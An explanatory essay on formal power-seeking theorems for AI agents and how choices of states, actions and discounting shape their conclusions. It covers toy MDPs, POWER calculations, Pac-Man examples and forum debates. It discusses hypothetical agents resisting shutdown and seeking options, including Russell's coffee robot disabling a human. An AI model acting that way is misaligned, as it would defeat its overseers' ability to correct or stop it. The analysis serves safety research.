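# How the choice of states, actions and time steps shapes theorems about power-seeking AI

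## What are power-seeking theorems, and what is an environment model?

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about artificial agents whose goals are unknown. They bear on a long-running argument in artificial intelligence (AI) over whether a machine that pursues its goal very competently will tend to avoid shutdown and gather the means to do more, whatever that goal is. The best-known theorems concern an idealised agent that moves step by step around a map of situations and collects points for the situations it visits. On maps with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning the points make it best for the agent to stay running and keep many situations within reach.

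An environment model consists of a list of states (the situations the world can be in), a list of actions, and a rule that gives the chance of each next state after each action. Someone has to write the model before any of the theorems can apply, and their choices affect the conclusion.

### The claim that came before the proofs

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro first made the informal case in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a robot built only to play chess, which has a reason to stop anyone turning it off because it can't play chess while it is off. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, he argued that such systems also have a reason to acquire space,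 time, free energy and matter, since having more of these helps with almost any goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental value is something worth having for the sake of something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental values improve an agent's chances of success across "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even without a survival instinct.

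The second half of Bostrom's phrase, about situations, gets less attention than the first, but he took it seriously. He noted that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks technology to make it easy, or for one among rivals of similar strength.

People disagreed sharply about whether any of this was true. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the argument, while some members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face and screamed. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called earlier arguments "purely philosophical", obvious to some readers and preposterous to others. Their formal model divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent uses resources to act in each one. If gathering resources in a region yields at least as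 many as it uses, doing so never leaves the agent worse off, so an agent indifferent to what happens there has no reason to leave the region alone. They claimed to have shown Omohundro and Bostrom right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality", and conceded that real physics has no boundaries dividing the world into independent regions.

*Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces an exchange from a 2019 debate between AI researchers in which Stuart Russell made a simpler argument. He described a toy environment where the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human there might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the agent has no hatred or desire for power. Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and it is one for that environment and goal.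 But he chose the goal and included the button, so someone can accept every step of his argument and still doubt that real agents resemble the coffee robot.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) removed one of those two choices. It fixed a map and asked what the best behaviour looks like across all the goals an agent on that map could have. In Bostrom's terms, the goals range widely and the situation is taken as given. Most later theorems build on this framework. The philosopher Christian Tarsney values the work but thinks its reach is limited. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he points out that the theorems rest on fairly specific assumptions about how an agent's goal adds up over time, and on substantial ones about the decision situations the agent faces.

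### A map with eight states

Their main example is a fork in the road. The agent begins at a state called Start (a star in the original drawing) and can go left, go right or shut down. Each side is a little room with an entrance and two further states. This is the whole environment:

| State | Where the agent can go next |
| --- | --- |
| Start | L0, R0 or Off |
| L0 (left entrance) | L1 or L2 |
| L1 | L1 or L2 |
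| L2 | L1 only |
| R0 (right entrance) | R1 or R2 |
| R1 | R1 or R2 |
| R2 | R1 or R2 |
| Off (shutdown) | Off only |

A model of this kind, once it includes rewards, is called a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there. In this example every action has one certain result, but the theorems also allow transitions that involve chance. The agent always knows which state it is in, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is untrue of most real-world tasks.

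Off is a terminal state, so the agent remains there whatever it does. The agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 for as long as it likes, and it can also leave. The two rooms differ only at L2, where the agent cannot stay. It has to step back to L1 and can return to L2 only on the step after that.

A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state. This map allows 96 policies (three choices at Start, two at each of five other states, one at L2 and one at Off), though many differ only in states that the agent never enters. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state, so a goal on this map is a list of eight numbers. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives an example that assigns 3 to Off, 2 to each of L1 and L2, 1 to each of R1 and R2, and 0 to the rest. An agent with that goal should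 shut itself down at once. Such goals exist on any map with a reachable shutdown state, and the theorems compare the number of these goals with the number of others.

The last component is the discount rate, γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the reward for each further step of delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts for half its value, and one two steps away counts for a quarter. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. An optimal policy collects the largest possible discounted total reward, and Turner and colleagues treat optimal policies as a reasonable formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents".

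### Counting visits

The mathematics is much easier if one tracks the agent's visits to each state instead of its rewards. Suppose the agent starts at Start, goes right to R0, moves to R2 and stays there, with γ = 0.5. The visit to Start counts as 1, and the visit to R0 one step later counts as 0.5. The visits to R2 on every later step count as 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which sums to 0.5. These totals are the discounted visit counts, and every other state has a count of 0.

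A policy's value depends on the policy only through these counts, which stay the same when the goal changes. Its value for a given goal is the sum, over all states, of the state's count times its reward. For example, if R2 has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, this policy's value is 0.5.

Turner and colleagues call the list of counts a visit distribution, and they represent the options at a state by the set of visit distributions that policies can produce from there. At Off the set has one member, since every policy does the same thing. At L1 it has two, one from staying forever and one from alternating between L1 and L2. At R1 it has three, from staying, alternating between R1 and R2, or moving to R2 and remaining there. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than both of the others, so for most purposes it can be ignored. A visit distribution always adds up to 1/(1−γ),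 which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9, so policies differ only in how they spread that total over the states.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. One could measure it at a state by finding the value of the best policy from that state for each of many goals, then averaging those values. They call this average optimal value and found two faults in it.

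It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient. With rewards drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the average optimal value of the shutdown state is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although a machine that is off has not gained any control over anything in between. Their measure, which they write in capitals, corrects both:

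POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from state s for a given goal, and R(s) is the reward that goal assigns to s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present visit. The discounted weights on future visits then add up to γ/(1−γ), which is 9 of the original 10 when γ is 0.9. Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes these weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of future rewards, with nearer steps weighted more heavily. POWER therefore stays within the range of the rewards, such as 0 to 1, however much the agent discounts the future.

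In a deterministic world, an older measure called information-theoretic empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of sensor states the agent can reach in n steps. Turner and colleagues objected that the choice of n is arbitrary, and gave an example in which the result keeps changing depending on whether n is odd or even. POWER uses a discount rate instead of a fixed number of steps.

POWER still depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is "be at Off", then Off has the highest POWER on the map. The theorems therefore compare each goal with all the goals obtained by swapping which states receive which rewards.

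### Working the numbers

Turner and colleagues computed values for the case where each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Every number in that range is equally likely, and knowing one state's reward doesn't help predict its neighbour's.

Once the agent enters Off, the shutdown state, it gets Off's reward on every future step. The weighted average of those rewards is just Off's reward, and a uniform draw of that reward averages 1/2. So Off has POWER 1/2 at every discount rate.

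In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in R1 or move to R2 and remain there. The best policy picks whichever state has the higher reward and collects it from the next step onwards. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so R1 has POWER 2/3, again at every discount rate.

In the left-hand room, the agent starts at L1, where the reward is x, and the reward at L2 is y. If x is larger, the agent stays at L1 and gets x every time. If y is larger, it alternates between the two states and gets y, x, y, x and so on, which has a discounted average of (y + γx)/(1 + γ). In both cases, the discounted average equals (max(x, y) + γx)/(1 + γ). Over the random draws of x and y, the larger of the two averages 2/3 and x averages 1/2, so the overall average is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

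As γ goes from 0 to 1, this falls from 2/3 to 7/12. A very impatient agent gives weight only to the next step, when L1 offers the same choice of two states as R1 does. A patient agent also gives weight to later steps, and it can occupy L2 only every other step. The same calculation started from L2 gives (1/2 + 2γ/3)/(1 + γ), which rises with γ.

| Discount rate γ | Off | L2 | L1 | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
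| near 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.579 | 0.588 | 0.667 |
| near 1 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.667 |

The two left-hand states end up with nearly the same POWER because it makes little difference to a patient agent which of two connected states it is in. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step, in both directions and with certainty, the POWER of those states differs by at most 1−γ times the range of the rewards.

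Because the formula leaves out the present reward, POWER depends only on where the agent can go next. L0 leads to the same states as L1, so they have the same POWER, and so do R0 and R1 for the same reason. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER, so ties count. At Start, going right (2/3) seeks more POWER than going left (between 7/12 and 2/3), and both seek more than shutting down (1/2).

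The "best policy" in the formula is a strong idealisation. Turner and colleagues observe that some policy has the reader buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They give an example of an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding particular actions among an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniform and the agent is fully patient, an agent that has not found those actions gets the best of three final states and has a power of 3/4, while one that knows the whole environment gets the best of five and has a power of 5/6.

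In general, if the agent can move to any of n states in its next step, and can then remain in the one it chooses but can't leave that group, uniform rewards give a POWER of n/(n+1), or 1/2 for one state, 2/3 for two and 9/10 for nine. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the average value of the highest reward in the model. With uniform rewards, this limit is 8/9 for a model with eight states, and it rises as states are added.

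Off gets 1/2 because the model has one state for a machine that is off, and R1 gets 2/3 because the right-hand room has two states where the agent can settle. If R1 and R2 were a single state, the right-hand room would also score 1/2. Thorstad instead replaces the shutdown state with a large connected network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. By the same theorems, most goals then favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. Every number in the table comes from counting the states that someone chose to include in the model, so a different choice could change the conclusion.

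## How do the theorems get from a map of states to a tendency to seek power?

Turner and colleagues swap a goal's rewards between states in every possible way, then count how many of the resulting goals favour each choice. A game with three endings illustrates how the count works.

### Ghost, apple, cherry

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) reduces the video game Pac-Man to a single decision. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he lives and can finish at an apple or at a cherry. The three endings are terminal states, and the agent's goal assigns each one a utility, a number for how good that ending is. If the ghost has utility 10, the apple 5 and the cherry 0, the agent should go left and die.

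The six ways to assign 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings give six goals, which together form the orbit of the original goal.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best ending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |

Two goals favour death and four favour survival. In either goal that favours death, swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's makes the apple best, and swapping it with the cherry's makes the cherry best. The four resulting goals are all different, so at least twice as many goals favour survival as death. The same argument works for any three different utilities.

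The numbers 10, 10 and 0 can be assigned to the ghost and the two fruits in three ways. In two of them the ghost ties with a fruit for best, and in the third both fruits beat the ghost. So one goal favours survival, none favours death, and the two ties count for neither side.

Turner and colleagues say that a comparison holds for "most" goals when, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour one side as strictly favour the other. The two numbers can be equal, so "most" in these theorems can mean exactly half. Several of the theorems have a stronger version, in which the reverse comparison fails, so in at least one orbit the favoured side has strictly more members than the other.

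The count gives every member of an orbit equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such results bear on the risk from real AI. The count becomes an ordinary probability if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Swapping states then leaves the joint distribution of rewards unchanged, so its orbit has only one member and "for most" becomes an inequality between two probabilities.

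### Copying one room into another

On the eight-state map, the left and right rooms have the same layout, except that the agent can stay in R2 but not in L2. If we exchange L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, everything the agent can do from L1 becomes something it can do from R1. Staying in L1 becomes staying in R1, and alternating between L1 and L2 becomes alternating between R1 and R2. In Turner and colleagues' terms, the futures at R1 contain a copy of the futures at L1. The exchange must swap states in pairs or leave them in place.

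Proposition 6.6 of "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that if the futures at one state contain a copy of the futures at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most goals, at every discount rate. The copy can leave out any of the second state's futures that are never strictly best for any goal.

For example, if the rewards are 0.9 for L1, 0.4 for L2, 0.2 for R1 and 0.6 for R2, a very patient agent starting at L1 does best by staying there, for an average reward of 0.9. Starting at R1, it does best by moving to R2, for an average of 0.6, so L1 is the better starting state. Swapping the rewards along with the states gives R1 0.9, R2 0.4, L1 0.2 and L2 0.6. R1 is now better, because the agent can get 0.9 by staying there, while its best plan from L1 is to alternate between L1 and L2, for an average of 0.4.

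The swap reverses the order for any goal that values L1 above R1. R1 becomes worth at least what L1 was worth before, because every future at L1 has a copy at R1. L1 becomes worth at most what R1 was worth before, because its futures now earn what some of R1's futures earned. Each goal that favours L1 therefore has a partner that favours R1. Different goals have different partners, because repeating the swap restores the original goal, so at least as many goals favour R1 as favour L1.

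Under most goals, Off has no more POWER than L1, and under most goals, L1 has no more than R1. But Turner and colleagues note that the goals in those two majorities may differ, so it doesn't follow that the three states have that order under most goals.

Proposition 6.9 extends the comparison from states to actions. Suppose the futures after one action contain a copy of the futures after another. Then, for most goals, the first action seeks at least as much POWER as the second, provided the agent can't return to the starting point after taking the second. The first action is also at least as likely to be optimal for most goals, provided the agent can reach the states that follow the two actions only by taking one of them at the starting point. Going right from Start meets both conditions when compared with going left. Going right also lets the agent settle in R2, a future with no counterpart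 on the left, so the stronger version of the result applies.

The proposition doesn't cover the choice between going right and shutting down on the same map. An agent that shuts down collects Off's reward from the next step onward. An agent that goes right must first pass through R0, where it can't stay, so none of its futures copies the shutdown future of occupying one state from the next step onward, and the proposition's condition fails. The proposition therefore doesn't settle which choice is better for more goals, but it can be calculated directly if the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Going right earns a discounted average reward of (1−γ) times R0's reward plus γ times the larger of R1's and R2's. The expected value of this is 1/2 + γ/6. That is also the probability that going right beats shutting down, because a uniform draw between 0 and 1 falls below any number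 in that range with a probability equal to the number. With γ = 0.9, going right beats shutting down for 65% of goals.

### Where patient agents end up

Turner and colleagues say the symmetry requirements of Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 are hard to satisfy. The requirements loosen when the agent is fully patient (γ = 1), because it then cares only about its long-run average reward. That average depends only on the agent's lasting outcome, the share of time it eventually spends in each state. From Start, five lasting outcomes are worth considering: resting in L1, splitting time equally between L1 and L2, resting in Off, resting in R1 and resting in R2.

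Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of lasting outcomes. If one set contains a copy of the other, and neither shares any state with the outcomes left out of the comparison, then most goals favour ending up in the larger set. For example, {R1, R2} contains a copy of {Off}, since exchanging Off with R1 turns {Off} into {R1}, which is part of {R1, R2}. R0 no longer prevents the comparison.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which the agent can rest, not just shutdown. If the agent could also come to rest somewhere else, most goals make it at least as good to end up outside that state, and with a third resting place the stronger version holds. On the map, most goals therefore also favour ending up somewhere other than R1. But the agent can pass through R1 and leave again, whereas it can end up outside Off only by never entering it. Turner and colleagues make the same contrast with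 a robot in a room. Most goals don't have it idle for ever on one particular spot, but it may well cross that spot.

Many later arguments about modelling choices rest on a counting rule that follows from this setting. Suppose one branch leads to n lasting outcomes and the other to m, each a single state, with rewards drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the branch with n outcomes is best with probability n/(n+m). Against one shutdown state, a branch with two outcomes is best for 2/3 of goals, one with nine for 90% and one with 999 for 99.9%. This rule holds for any continuous distribution, whereas the POWER formula n/(n+1) holds only for uniform rewards.

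The eight-state map almost fits the rule. Counting only the four resting places gives 50% for going right and 25% each for going left and shutting down. But the agent can also alternate between L1 and L2, which makes going left more likely. For uniform rewards, the actual figures are about 47% for right, 29% for left and 24% for shutting down. Right is still exactly twice as likely as shutting down. If the agent cared only about the next step, each action would have a one-third chance, because each leads to one next state.

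These results are for a discount rate γ of exactly 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left to future work whether results about optimal choice extend in the same way.

### Agents that don't choose the best outcome

The swapping argument works under a much weaker assumption than that the agent chooses optimally. Turner and Tadepalli treat an agent as any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a goal, and returns the probability of each kind of outcome. The procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A.

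The n-fold version requires n such permutations for each orbit. Every permuted parameter must be one the procedure could receive, and two different permutations must never produce the same parameter. Theorem 3.6 then follows by counting. Each parameter that favours A has n partners that favour B, and no partner is counted twice, so in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. For Pac-Man, n is 2.

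Turner and Tadepalli worked through the six Pac-Man goals under several decision rules. A Boltzmann-rational agent picks an outcome at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with the outcome's utility. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility is at least a set threshold, which is 3 in this example.

| How the agent chooses | Goals favouring survival | Ties | Goals favouring death |
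| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Any ending, at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The caption gives the share favouring survival as two-thirds for each of the first four, but the figures for the satisficer include four ties. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because it requires at least twice as many cases favouring survival as favouring the alternative, and two cases favour survival while none favour the alternative.

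An agent that tries to bring about the worst outcome is as likely to survive as one that tries to bring about the best. The tendency arises because survival can lead to two endings and death to only one, and it depends very little on how sensibly the agent chooses. The parameter that determines the agent's choice doesn't have to be a goal. In another example, the agent receives a whole number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1, so it survives for five of the six possible numbers.

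In general, if the outcomes in B contain n copies of those in A that don't interfere with one another, B is better than A for at least n times as many reward functions as the reverse. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if going right leads to 500 times as many options, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions, and Turner and Tadepalli later proved it.

Some procedures aren't retargetable, such as an agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its goal. DQN, an early deep-learning method for training game-playing agents, wasn't retargetable in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure while avoiding traps. DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no change of reward could send its agents elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, because much of a method's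 usefulness comes from being able to train agents for many different tasks. If that is right, the n-to-one ratios become more relevant as training improves, but they still apply only to choices where the outcomes on one side contain copies of those on the other.

### Branches that rejoin

The action that is best for most goals can lead to the state with less POWER. Turner first took one of his results to mean roughly that agents go where the POWER is. His forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with spotting the mistake and uses an example that Shah suggested. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career. College remains available after trade school, so trade school leaves three careers open and college only two. If the student is patient and rewards are uniformly distributed,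 trade school has POWER of 3/4 and college has 2/3. But the student can reach two of the three careers by going straight to college, and gains nothing from going to trade school first if they want one of those. By the counting rule, going straight to college is best for 2/3 of goals.

Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem in which agents simply seek out the most powerful states. Turner and colleagues later used an environment with the same four numbers, 3/4 against 2/3 and 1/3 against 2/3, to prove that seeking more POWER doesn't imply being optimal more often. The implication fails there because the branches rejoin. Theorem 6.13 excludes such cases by requiring outcomes that share no states. Turner and colleagues recommend looking for forks where two actions lead to separate sets of lasting outcomes.

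A commenter who posts as ofer, on the forums where Turner presented this work, pressed the point with a car on a one-way street. In each state the car can stay or move on to the next, and the final state stands for shutdown. With five states, a patient agent and independent uniform rewards, the numbers are as follows for an agent that starts in each state:

| State | Staying is best | Moving on is best | POWER |
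| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 5/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 (shutdown) | – | – | 1/2 |

In the first three states, most goals favour moving on, even though every move reduces POWER. Turner replied that most goals still favour ending up somewhere other than the last state, which is also true (4/5 of them, starting from state 1). He agreed that the paper, at that time, hadn't explained simply when the theorems apply to an agent's next action. The one-way street doesn't meet the condition of separateness, because every state the agent can still reach after staying in state 1, except state 1 itself, can also be reached after moving on.

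In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a page of forum exchanges (TurnTrout is Turner's username), one participant also objects to the measure, because in an environment like this a very patient agent that wanted as much POWER as possible would stay in its first state forever. The participant adds that people don't usually become less powerful by paying their college tuition, even though they lose the option of not paying it. That seems right, and it means that a drop in POWER sometimes results simply from making a choice.

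The forum post *From single choice to successive choices* concludes, subject to a proof still to be written, that symmetry at each choice isn't enough. We also need to know whether the options that give up power at successive choices are disjoint. The counting rule suggests why. Suppose an agent passes three exits, each leading to a different terminal state, and has two lasting outcomes beyond the last exit. Continuing is best for 4/5 of goals at the first exit, 3/4 of the remainder at the second and 2/3 of those left at the third. At each exit, most of the remaining goals favour continuing, yet only 2/5 of all goals favour continuing past all three. If all three exits led to the same shutdown state, the figure would be 2/3.

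### Chance, cycles and the vase

Randomness can also make the theorems hard to apply. In ofer's version of Pac-Man, at least one ghost moves at random. Dying now leads to one particular final state with certainty, whereas staying alive leads to a range of possible final states whatever the agent does, because each state records where the ghosts are. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a random one, so the futures open to a living Pac-Man include no copy of the future in which he dies now. Turner and colleagues also wrote that irregular randomness can make the similarity required by Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

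Turner replied to ofer that an environment with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He sketched an argument that, for uniform rewards, the probability that an action is optimal should change smoothly as the available futures change. The fruit example supports him on averages. Suppose Pac-Man gets the fruit he aims for only 90% of the time and the other fruit otherwise, while moving toward the ghost still always gets him caught. With independent uniform utilities, survival is best for about 63% of goals, down from 67%.

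The 2021 theorems are strong because they hold for every goal's orbit, but a 10% chance of slipping is enough to break that guarantee here. With utilities of 10, 9.5 and 0, death is best when the ghost has 10. It is also best when the ghost has 9.5, because death gives a certain 9.5 while aiming for the fruit worth 10 yields 9 on average. Survival is best only when the ghost has 0. Four of the six goals therefore favour death, whereas four favoured survival without the randomness.

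ofer also argued that the theorems may fail on maps with cycles, and that they don't apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action. The point about cycles is correct as a warning, though cycles do no harm by themselves, since both rooms on the eight-state map contain one. A cycle needs a matching cycle on the other side. If the right-hand branch were a thousand separate resting places, it would contain no copy of alternating between L1 and L2, and the theorems would have nothing to offer on a choice that nearly all random goals would settle in favour of going right.

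The theorems can still apply when some actions are reversible. If an agent can walk back and forth between two cells, the theorems generally can't determine which cell it should step into next, because each leads to the other. But if one cell also has an exit to shutdown, Corollary 6.14 still applies, and most goals favour not taking the exit. Turner cared most about this case and pointed out that it automatically meets the separateness condition, since a machine that is off can't do anything else.

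Turner and ofer also disagreed about whether a robot crossing a room would break a vase. Turner and colleagues had suggested that it will tend not to break the vase immediately, since doing so reduces its options. ofer objected that any goal that prefers the vase intact can be turned into one that prefers it broken by swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state, so the goals that aren't indifferent are evenly split. Turner answered that the claim was about breaking the vase immediately, and that it held because a robot with an intact vase can do a counterpart of anything it could do with a broken one, and can also break the vase later. ofer wasn't persuaded. Turner conceded that most agents might break the vase eventually, and that this depends on how finely the model divides up the final states and how many of them have the vase broken or intact.

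## What happens when one state is split into many, or many are merged into one?

A modeller can split one state into several or merge several into one. For example, a model can have a single state for a machine that is off, or a separate state for each room the switched-off machine might be in. Because the theorems rely on counting outcomes, splitting and merging can change the share of goals that favour shutting down. The direction of the change depends mostly on whether the agent controls which of the split states it reaches.

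### Splitting the shutdown state

Suppose a patient agent can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two survival outcomes. If the three outcomes have independent uniform rewards, shutting down is best for 1/3 of goals by the counting rule.

If we split the shutdown outcome into k versions and let the agent choose among them, as if it could pick the room in which it powers down, then by the same rule the share of goals that favour shutdown becomes k/(k+2). That share is 1/2 with two versions and 2/3 with four. With four versions, the shutdown side contains two copies of the survival side, so by Turner and Tadepalli's theorem at least twice as many goals in every orbit favour shutting down as favour surviving. This reverses the original two-to-one majority for survival. Thorstad's Dreamland works in the same way.

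Suppose instead that the environment picks the version at random, each with probability 1/k. The agent still decides whether to shut down but can't choose the version, so shutting down is worth the average of the k rewards, M. Each of the two survival outcomes has a uniform reward, which falls below M with probability M, so both fall below it with probability M². The share of goals favouring shutdown is the average of M² over all possible values of the k rewards.

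The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. M averages 1/2, so the first term is 1/4. A single uniform reward has variance 1/12, and the average of k independent ones has variance 1/(12k). The share is therefore 1/4 + 1/(12k), which equals the original 1/3 when k = 1 and falls towards 1/4 as k grows.

| Versions of shutdown (k) | Shutdown best if the agent chooses the version | Shutdown best if chance chooses it |
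| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 83.3% | 25.8% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 25.1% |

Averaging over many versions of shutdown brings its value close to 1/2, which is seldom higher than the value of the better of two survival outcomes.

The figures in the middle column hold for any continuous distribution of rewards, but those in the last column require a uniform one. If most rewards are small and a few are very large, as in an exponential distribution, the share of goals that favour shutting down under random picking approaches 40% as k grows, instead of 25%. The share is higher still among goals that value exactly one state. An agent with such a goal should shut down whenever the state it values is one of the k versions, even though it will get that version only one time in k, because surviving gives it nothing. With ten random versions, 10/12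 of these goals (83%) favour shutting down, against 26% of goals with uniform rewards. But in the orbit of a goal that dislikes exactly one state and likes all the others equally, most goals favour surviving. Since neither option is favoured by a majority in every orbit, the theorems can't show whether most goals favour shutting down or surviving here.

A modeller can also add random detail to the survival outcomes. If chance splits all three outcomes into k versions each, they remain alike and shutdown is best for exactly 1/3 of goals. If chance splits only the two survival outcomes, each is worth about 1/2 when k is large, and a single shutdown state beats both for about half of all goals. A modeller who describes a running machine's surroundings in great detail but keeps one state for "off" can therefore make shutdown look better without giving the agent any reason to want it.

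All of these figures assume that each version has its own reward. If every goal assigns the same reward to all k versions of shutdown, shutdown is still best for 1/3 of goals, whatever the value of k. A split adds options only if the agent can choose between the versions and its goals reward them differently. Merging the two survival outcomes into one raises the share of goals for which shutdown is best from 1/3 to 1/2.

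### Adding a log of past actions

ofer, the commenter who proposed the one-way street, used a much larger split to question what POWER says about complex environments. His idea was to add to every state a log of all the actions the agent has taken so far. Two routes to the same place then end in different states, because their logs differ. This is known as unrolling the model, since a map with loops and junctions becomes a tree whose branches never meet.

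Suppose an agent controls a machine with two buttons, A and B. On the first step, A shuts the machine down and B keeps it running. On each of the next ten steps, the agent presses A or B again. If the machine is running, A moves it to a left-hand position and B moves it to a right-hand one. If it is off, neither button does anything. After the last press, the machine stays where it is forever.

Without a log, the three endings are off, left and right. With a log, each of the ten presses doubles the number of possible records, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 endings on each side of the first choice. If every ending has its own independent reward, shutting down is best for a patient agent under exactly half of all goals. States at the same step have identical trees ahead of them and therefore equal POWER. If the log never ended, every state would have the same tree ahead of it, so POWER would be equal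 everywhere and staying on would have no advantage.

But a machine that has been shut down doesn't press buttons. The shutdown side has 1,024 endings only if the agent keeps choosing between A and B for ten steps after shutdown and the log records those choices. If the log stops at shutdown, that side has one ending against 1,024, and shutting down is best for one goal in 1,025. If the machine needs five more presses to power down, the shutdown side has 32 endings, and shutting down is best for about 3% of goals.

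| What the model records | Shutdown endings | Survival endings | Goals favouring shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No log | 1 | 2 | 33.3% |
| Every press, including presses after shutdown | 1,024 | 1,024 | 50.0% |
| Presses up to shutdown only | 1 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| Every press, but goals ignore the log | 1,024 | 1,024 | 33.3% |

Turner made essentially this objection, saying that no ordinary environment contains a logger that keeps recording an agent's actions after the agent has been blown up. ofer had suggested a security camera as a realistic substitute, since its footage is part of the state of the room. Turner answered that the camera stops recording the robot's actions once the robot is destroyed, so the usual arguments for avoiding destruction apply.

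ofer replied that the agent need not be dead. It could go on choosing while its robot body sits sealed in a small box, unable to affect anything outside. That seems to me a description of confinement rather than shutdown. An agent in a box still has choices, and whether they are worth as much to it as the choices outside depends on how much its goals value the arrangement of things in the box.

He also argued more generally that in a deterministic world whose past can be worked out from its present, the current state implicitly contains a complete log, because anyone who knew the state exactly could calculate which actions led to it. He allowed one exception, for cases where several actions cause the same transition. Terminal states, the case in dispute, fall under that exception, because Turner and colleagues define them as states where every action has the same result.

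Turner and ofer disagreed more deeply about what unrolling does to goals. ofer thought it absurd that a recorder that affects nothing else could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner accepted that it does disappear for most goals over the logged model, and explained why. In the original model, a goal assigns a reward to each place the machine can be. Carried over to the logged model, it gives the same reward to every log that ends with the machine off, so the same choices remain optimal and the share stays at 1/3 (the last row of the table). When each log gets an independent reward, nearly all the goals are new ones, such as producing one particular sequence of ten button presses. Such goals can reward any behaviour, including a robot's constant twitching, an example Turner took from Rohin Shah.

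I think Turner is right that the log changes the set of goals but not the agent's situation. ofer replied that a log is a tiny part of the world and shouldn't affect most reasonable goals, which he wanted to weight by simplicity. His reply is about which goals to count, and it implies that we can't answer the question just by counting states.

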